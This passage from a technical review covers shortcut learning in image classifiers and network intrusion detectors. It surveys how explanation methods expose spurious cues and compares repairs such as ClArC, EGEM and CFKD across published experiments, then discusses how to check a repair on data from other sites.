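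Some cues also have no clear location. A heatmap can outline a tag, but it shows nothing obvious when the cue is a blurred background or noise spread over the whole image. In network data, the problem may be a feature's value rather than the feature itself. For example, an auditor could approve of Kitsune's reliance on packet volume without realising that the attack in the recording was unusually fast.

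Explanations that show no shortcut rule out only the shortcuts that the method would have exposed on the inputs examined and that the person reading the explanations would have recognised. The detector may still depend on a cue that is always present in the benchmark. The way to check is to test the detector on data from another source, where the cue is missing or no longer correlates with the label.

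### Few tests with users

Researchers can measure whether analysts would notice a shortcut, but in security they seldom do. In a 2023 review, Nadeem and colleagues went through more than 300 papers and analysed 75 in detail. Of these, 58% aimed to help the people who use a detector, such as security analysts. Only 14% of the reviewed work included a user study, and the median study had eight participants. Practice may have changed since then.

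Many researchers support their explanation tools with a few successful examples. Nadeem and colleagues warn that this invites cherry-picking, especially since the people who build these tools have different skills from their intended users. They note that even a simple tool that plots an autoencoder's reconstruction errors and lists the top anomalies can take analysts a full day to get used to.

A user study that only asks analysts whether they find an explanation convincing can measure the wrong thing. Haufe and colleagues point to a growing number of experiments in which explanations did not improve people's performance with an AI system, and in which people's trust was unrelated to how often the system was right. Experts may also reject a correct explanation because the model has found a real pattern that they don't know about. Adebayo and colleagues' study was more informative because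 the researchers had planted a shortcut in some of the models, so they knew which ones people should have rejected.

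## Removing the wrong cue and checking the repair

Once someone has found a wrong cue, they can remove it from the data, the input features, the model's internal features or the training objective. Each option needs different information and can do different damage.

| Where | Typical repair | What it needs | What it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | delete the affected examples, or add the artefact to every class | a list of affected examples, or a copy of the artefact | useful examples disappear along with the artefact |
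| Input features | drop a field or make it coarser | a cue confined to known fields | any real signal in those fields |
| Internal features | cancel a direction or weaken some units | examples with and without the artefact, or a clean set | valid features that share those units |
| Training objective | penalise use of the cue, or give more weight to groups where it misleads | masks over the artefact, or group labels | accuracy on ordinary examples |

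Deleting the watermarked pictures, for example, would remove a fifth of the horse pictures. Penalties on heatmaps may correct the explanation without correcting the model. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* points out that a model's heatmaps can change almost arbitrarily while its predictions stay the same.

### Coarser port numbers

Timestamps and addresses are simple to drop, but port numbers also contain some real information about the traffic. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) kept the ports but grouped them into four categories: none, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, and above 49151. They trained a decision tree and three small neural networks on traffic from one network of industrial devices, then tested them on two others.

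F1 was 0.97 on the original network, but SHAP showed that the tree's five most important inputs were all port categories, with 83% of the total importance. The most important, a missing destination port, occurred in 40.5% of the attack traffic on the original network and in 0.42% and 0.09% on the other two networks. F1 fell to between 0.18 and 0.28 on Gotham and between 0.09 and 0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT-2021. Flagging all traffic as an attack would have scored about 0.19 on Gotham and 0.14 on WUSTL, so all four models did worse than that on WUSTL.

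Hakim and colleagues conclude that grouping ports into coarser categories moves the shortcut instead of removing it. But the models had little else to use. Eight of their 16 inputs were port categories, four were TCP flags and four indicated the protocol, and the WUSTL records had no TCP flags.

### Class artefact compensation

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* treats an artefact as a direction in the network's *activations*, the outputs of its internal units. The method, class artefact compensation (ClArC), has four steps:

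1. Sort the images of one class into those with the artefact and those without, for instance by using SpRAy.
2. Run both groups through the network and record the activations a at a chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give the artefact's direction v.
4. Move activations along v to a fixed position, set by a reference point z:

h(a) = a − [v · (a − z)] v

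The projective version, P-ClArC, uses the average of the clean images as z and inserts h into the network as an extra layer, which doesn't require retraining. The augmentative version, A-ClArC, uses the average of the images with the artefact as z. It applies h to a random share of images from all classes while training continues, so the artefact no longer predicts the label. A-ClArC can also paste the artefact directly onto the images.

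Suppose one unit responds to horses and another to watermarks. An image of a watermarked horse has activations (3, 5), and the average for clean images is (2, 1). If the linear classifier finds the artefact direction v = (0, 1), P-ClArC changes the activations to (3, 1), which removes the watermark response and leaves the horse response unchanged. If it instead finds v = (0.6, 0.8), the result is (0.72, 1.96), which also removes most of the horse response. The method depends on finding a direction that captures the artefact and little else.

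The first test of A-ClArC used handwritten digits, with 20% of one class coloured. When every test digit was coloured, some networks' accuracy fell to about 10%. After further training with colour on 20% of every class, all the networks scored close to their usual 99%.

On ImageNet, pasting the artefact onto training images clearly helped with Chinese characters on pictures of cartons and with a jigsaw pattern. For the jigsaw pattern, accuracy recovered to about 50% when every test image had the artefact. Pasting made little difference for a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, but that watermark had hardly affected the network in the first place.

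Using directions in the activations seemed to work much better. The researchers simulated each of four artefacts by adding its direction, v, to the activations. In all four cases, the repaired network far outperformed one that had received the same amount of ordinary training, with no loss on unaltered images. But this test could show only that the network now ignored v. After one repair, heatmaps showed that the network still used much of a coloured pattern on pictures of ocarinas, probably because v didn't represent the pattern properly.

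*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) proposes subtracting the artefact's relevance from the class score. The method identifies several directions inside the network that together represent the artefact. These directions also carry some valid evidence, so the subtraction removes that too.

### Exposure minimisation

ClArC needs examples of the artefact. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) considers a user who has downloaded a model, has only clean examples, and sees nothing wrong in the explanations. Its method, explanation-guided exposure minimisation (EGEM), weakens the parts of the model that aren't used on the clean examples.

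In its simplified form, EGEM replaces each old weight w_old with the weight w that minimises

E[a²] (w − w_old)² + λw²

where E[a²] is the average squared activation of the unit feeding that connection, measured on the clean examples. The first term keeps the explanations of those examples close to the originals, and the second penalises all sensitivity, needed or not. Setting the slope to zero gives

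w = c × w_old, where c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ)

With λ = 1, a horse unit with an average squared activation of 9 keeps 90% of its strength. A watermark unit with an average of 0.01 keeps 1%, so it will have almost no effect if a watermark appears later, even if nobody knows that the unit responds to watermarks.

One unit may respond to both horses and watermarks, so a second version, PCA-EGEM, first converts the activations to the directions in which the clean examples vary most. It weakens the little-used directions and then converts the activations back. Linhardt and colleagues weakened these directions as much as they could without losing more than 5% of the accuracy on held-out clean examples.

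They used 700 correctly classified clean images per class and tested each model twice, first with the artefact on none of the test images and then with it on all of them. On handwritten digits with a small mark in the corner, the original network lost about 30% of its accuracy when every image had the mark. Either version of EGEM almost eliminated this loss, though accuracy on clean digits fell by up to 4%. On skin-lesion photographs with coloured patches, PCA-EGEM was the only method to raise accuracy on the altered images by more than 10 points, but it didn't remove the whole effect. No method helped with a grey frame around mountain bikes, possibly because the frame had little effect to begin with.

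The clearest figures come from a test on film reviews, in which the researchers added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive training reviews. Adding the same sentence to every test review cut accuracy from 92.4% to 50%. After repair with PCA-EGEM, accuracy was 90.1% without the sentence and 88.8% with it.

EGEM can also weaken useful features that are rare in the clean examples. In a classifier for blond hair, PCA-EGEM reduced the influence of shirt collars, which had counted against blondness, and the model found more blond men. But it found fewer blond people in hats or in blurry pictures, where the hair was hard to see and indirect cues had been useful.

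### Five methods under the same conditions

Delzer and Bender compared five repairs in April 2026 on the nine image datasets they had used to test SpRAy. They divided each dataset into four groups, according to the class and whether the misleading cue was present (or which of two forms it took). Eight of the datasets had only 800 training and 200 validation images, and their smallest groups had 8 and 2. The methods were:

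- *Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group.
- *Group DRO*, which trains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with high losses.
- *P-ClArC*, followed here by further training.
- *RR-ClArC*, which adds a penalty during training if the output is sensitive to the artefact's direction.
- *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), which alters images until the network changes its answer and asks an expert whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training data with its original label.

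The table shows averages of the published accuracies, with each group counting equally. The last two columns cover the five datasets for which SpRAy's labels were usable.

| Average group accuracy (%) | Nine datasets, true labels | Five datasets, true labels | Five datasets, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 64.7 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| DFR | 68.8 | 69.6 | 65.7 |
| Group DRO | 71.3 | 71.0 | 70.2 |
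| P-ClArC | 75.2 | 77.6 | 74.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9 | 79.1 | 75.8 |
| CFKD (no group labels) | 84.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |

CFKD performed best on six of the nine datasets, partly because of the feedback it received from an expert. This expert, a second network trained on balanced data, judged four altered versions of every training and validation image. A dataset of 1,000 images would therefore need 4,000 judgements, and a person could label every image for the cue with a quarter of that effort. But CFKD's expert doesn't need to know what the cue is, which helps when nobody has found it yet.

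The conditions also put DFR at a disadvantage. It normally uses images held back from training, but here it had to reuse 32 training images. The network usually classified these perfectly already, so DFR could learn little from them. On the one larger dataset, where it had 372 images, DFR raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, second only to CFKD.

CFKD did not help on one set of tissue images from two hospitals, where accuracy stayed at 75.4% and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender couldn't find out why, because they couldn't judge whether the altered tissue looked realistic. RR-ClArC was sensitive to its settings. With SpRAy labels, it made the ovarian follicle model worse, from 72.5% before the repair to 68.8% after.

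Those settings were hard to choose. With two validation images in a group, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a bad repair can look perfect by luck. Even on the follicles, where the validation groups were somewhat larger, the chosen version of P-ClArC reached 76.6% on the test images, while one that differed only in how it estimated v would have reached 81.1%.

### Detectors trained only on normal data

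These repairs were tested on classifiers, and most of them use labels to decide which association to break. A one-class detector has no attack labels, so nobody can balance attacks with and without the cue.

ClArC could still work if the artefact varies among the normal examples. A factory might have normal photographs with and without glare, which is enough to estimate v. For a detector based on squared distances, applying h to all inputs gives

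‖h(x) − h(u)‖² = ‖x − u‖² − [v · (x − u)]²

so the detector ignores differences along v and keeps the rest. Dropping a single input feature is the special case where v points along that feature. The cost is that the detector also becomes blind to real anomalies along v. If v represents brightness, a burnt part may pass inspection.

If the artefact occurs only in the attacks, v cannot be estimated from the normal data. One alternative is to add variety to the normal data, much as A-ClArC adds the artefact to every class. Mahoney and Chan did this by mixing real traffic into the DARPA recordings, though they also lost some legitimate detections.

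Exposure minimisation could seriously harm a one-class detector, because anomalies may activate the same units that normal examples barely activate. Suppose a crack produces an activation of 5 in a unit whose average squared activation on normal parts is 0.01. In a deep one-class model, that unit adds 25 to the anomaly score. With λ = 1, EGEM would reduce its contribution to about 0.002. A check on normal parts wouldn't reveal the harm, since the detector would still pass them.

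The repairs tried on industrial detectors are simpler, such as the blur layer and the averaged ensemble. De Santis and colleagues also removed distracting features from PatchCore, but this helped only slightly.

### Checking the repair

The original test score doesn't reliably show whether a repair worked, because it may fall when a model stops using a cue that gave correct answers. A better check is to compare the model's scores on two copies of a test set that differ only in the artefact, as Linhardt and colleagues did. The difference shows how much the model still depends on the artefact. For a one-class detector, engineers can add the artefact to normal inputs and count the extra false alarms, which requires no anomalies. They also need to test the detector on real anomalies without the artefact, since one that never raises an alarm would pass the false alarm test.

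The test data should come from capture sessions the model hasn't seen, preferably from another site, because sessions from one test bed can share machines and dates. If engineers use data from the new site to improve the model, they need another site for the final test. Hakim and colleagues raised their decision tree's F1 on Gotham from 0.170 to 0.638 by adding 14,805 labelled examples from that network to the training data, but this doesn't show that the tree would work on a third network.

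Scores from different sites are comparable only if the share of attacks is similar or the measure doesn't depend on it. Hakim and colleagues report that WUSTL looked easier than Gotham in balanced samples and harder in natural ones. But their published precision, recall and accuracy imply that attacks made up about 37% of the "balanced" WUSTL sample and only 10% of the Gotham one. A detector that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.54 on WUSTL and 0.19 on Gotham, which is enough to explain why WUSTL looked easier in the balanced samples.

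Measuring recall for each attack type can reveal losses that don't show up in an average. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, LightGBM's macro-F1 rose when it used only behavioural features, even though it no longer caught any DNS beacons. With the same features, the random forest and the neural network had almost identical macro-F1 scores, but the forest caught 98% of password-guessing flows and the neural network 66%. The dataset has only 223 of these flows, too few to affect the average much.

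The last step is to explain the repaired model again, preferably with a second method, and then alter the inputs the explanation highlights to see whether the output changes. Removing one shortcut can leave another in place, as Beltiukov and colleagues found when their models switched from time-to-live to window size.
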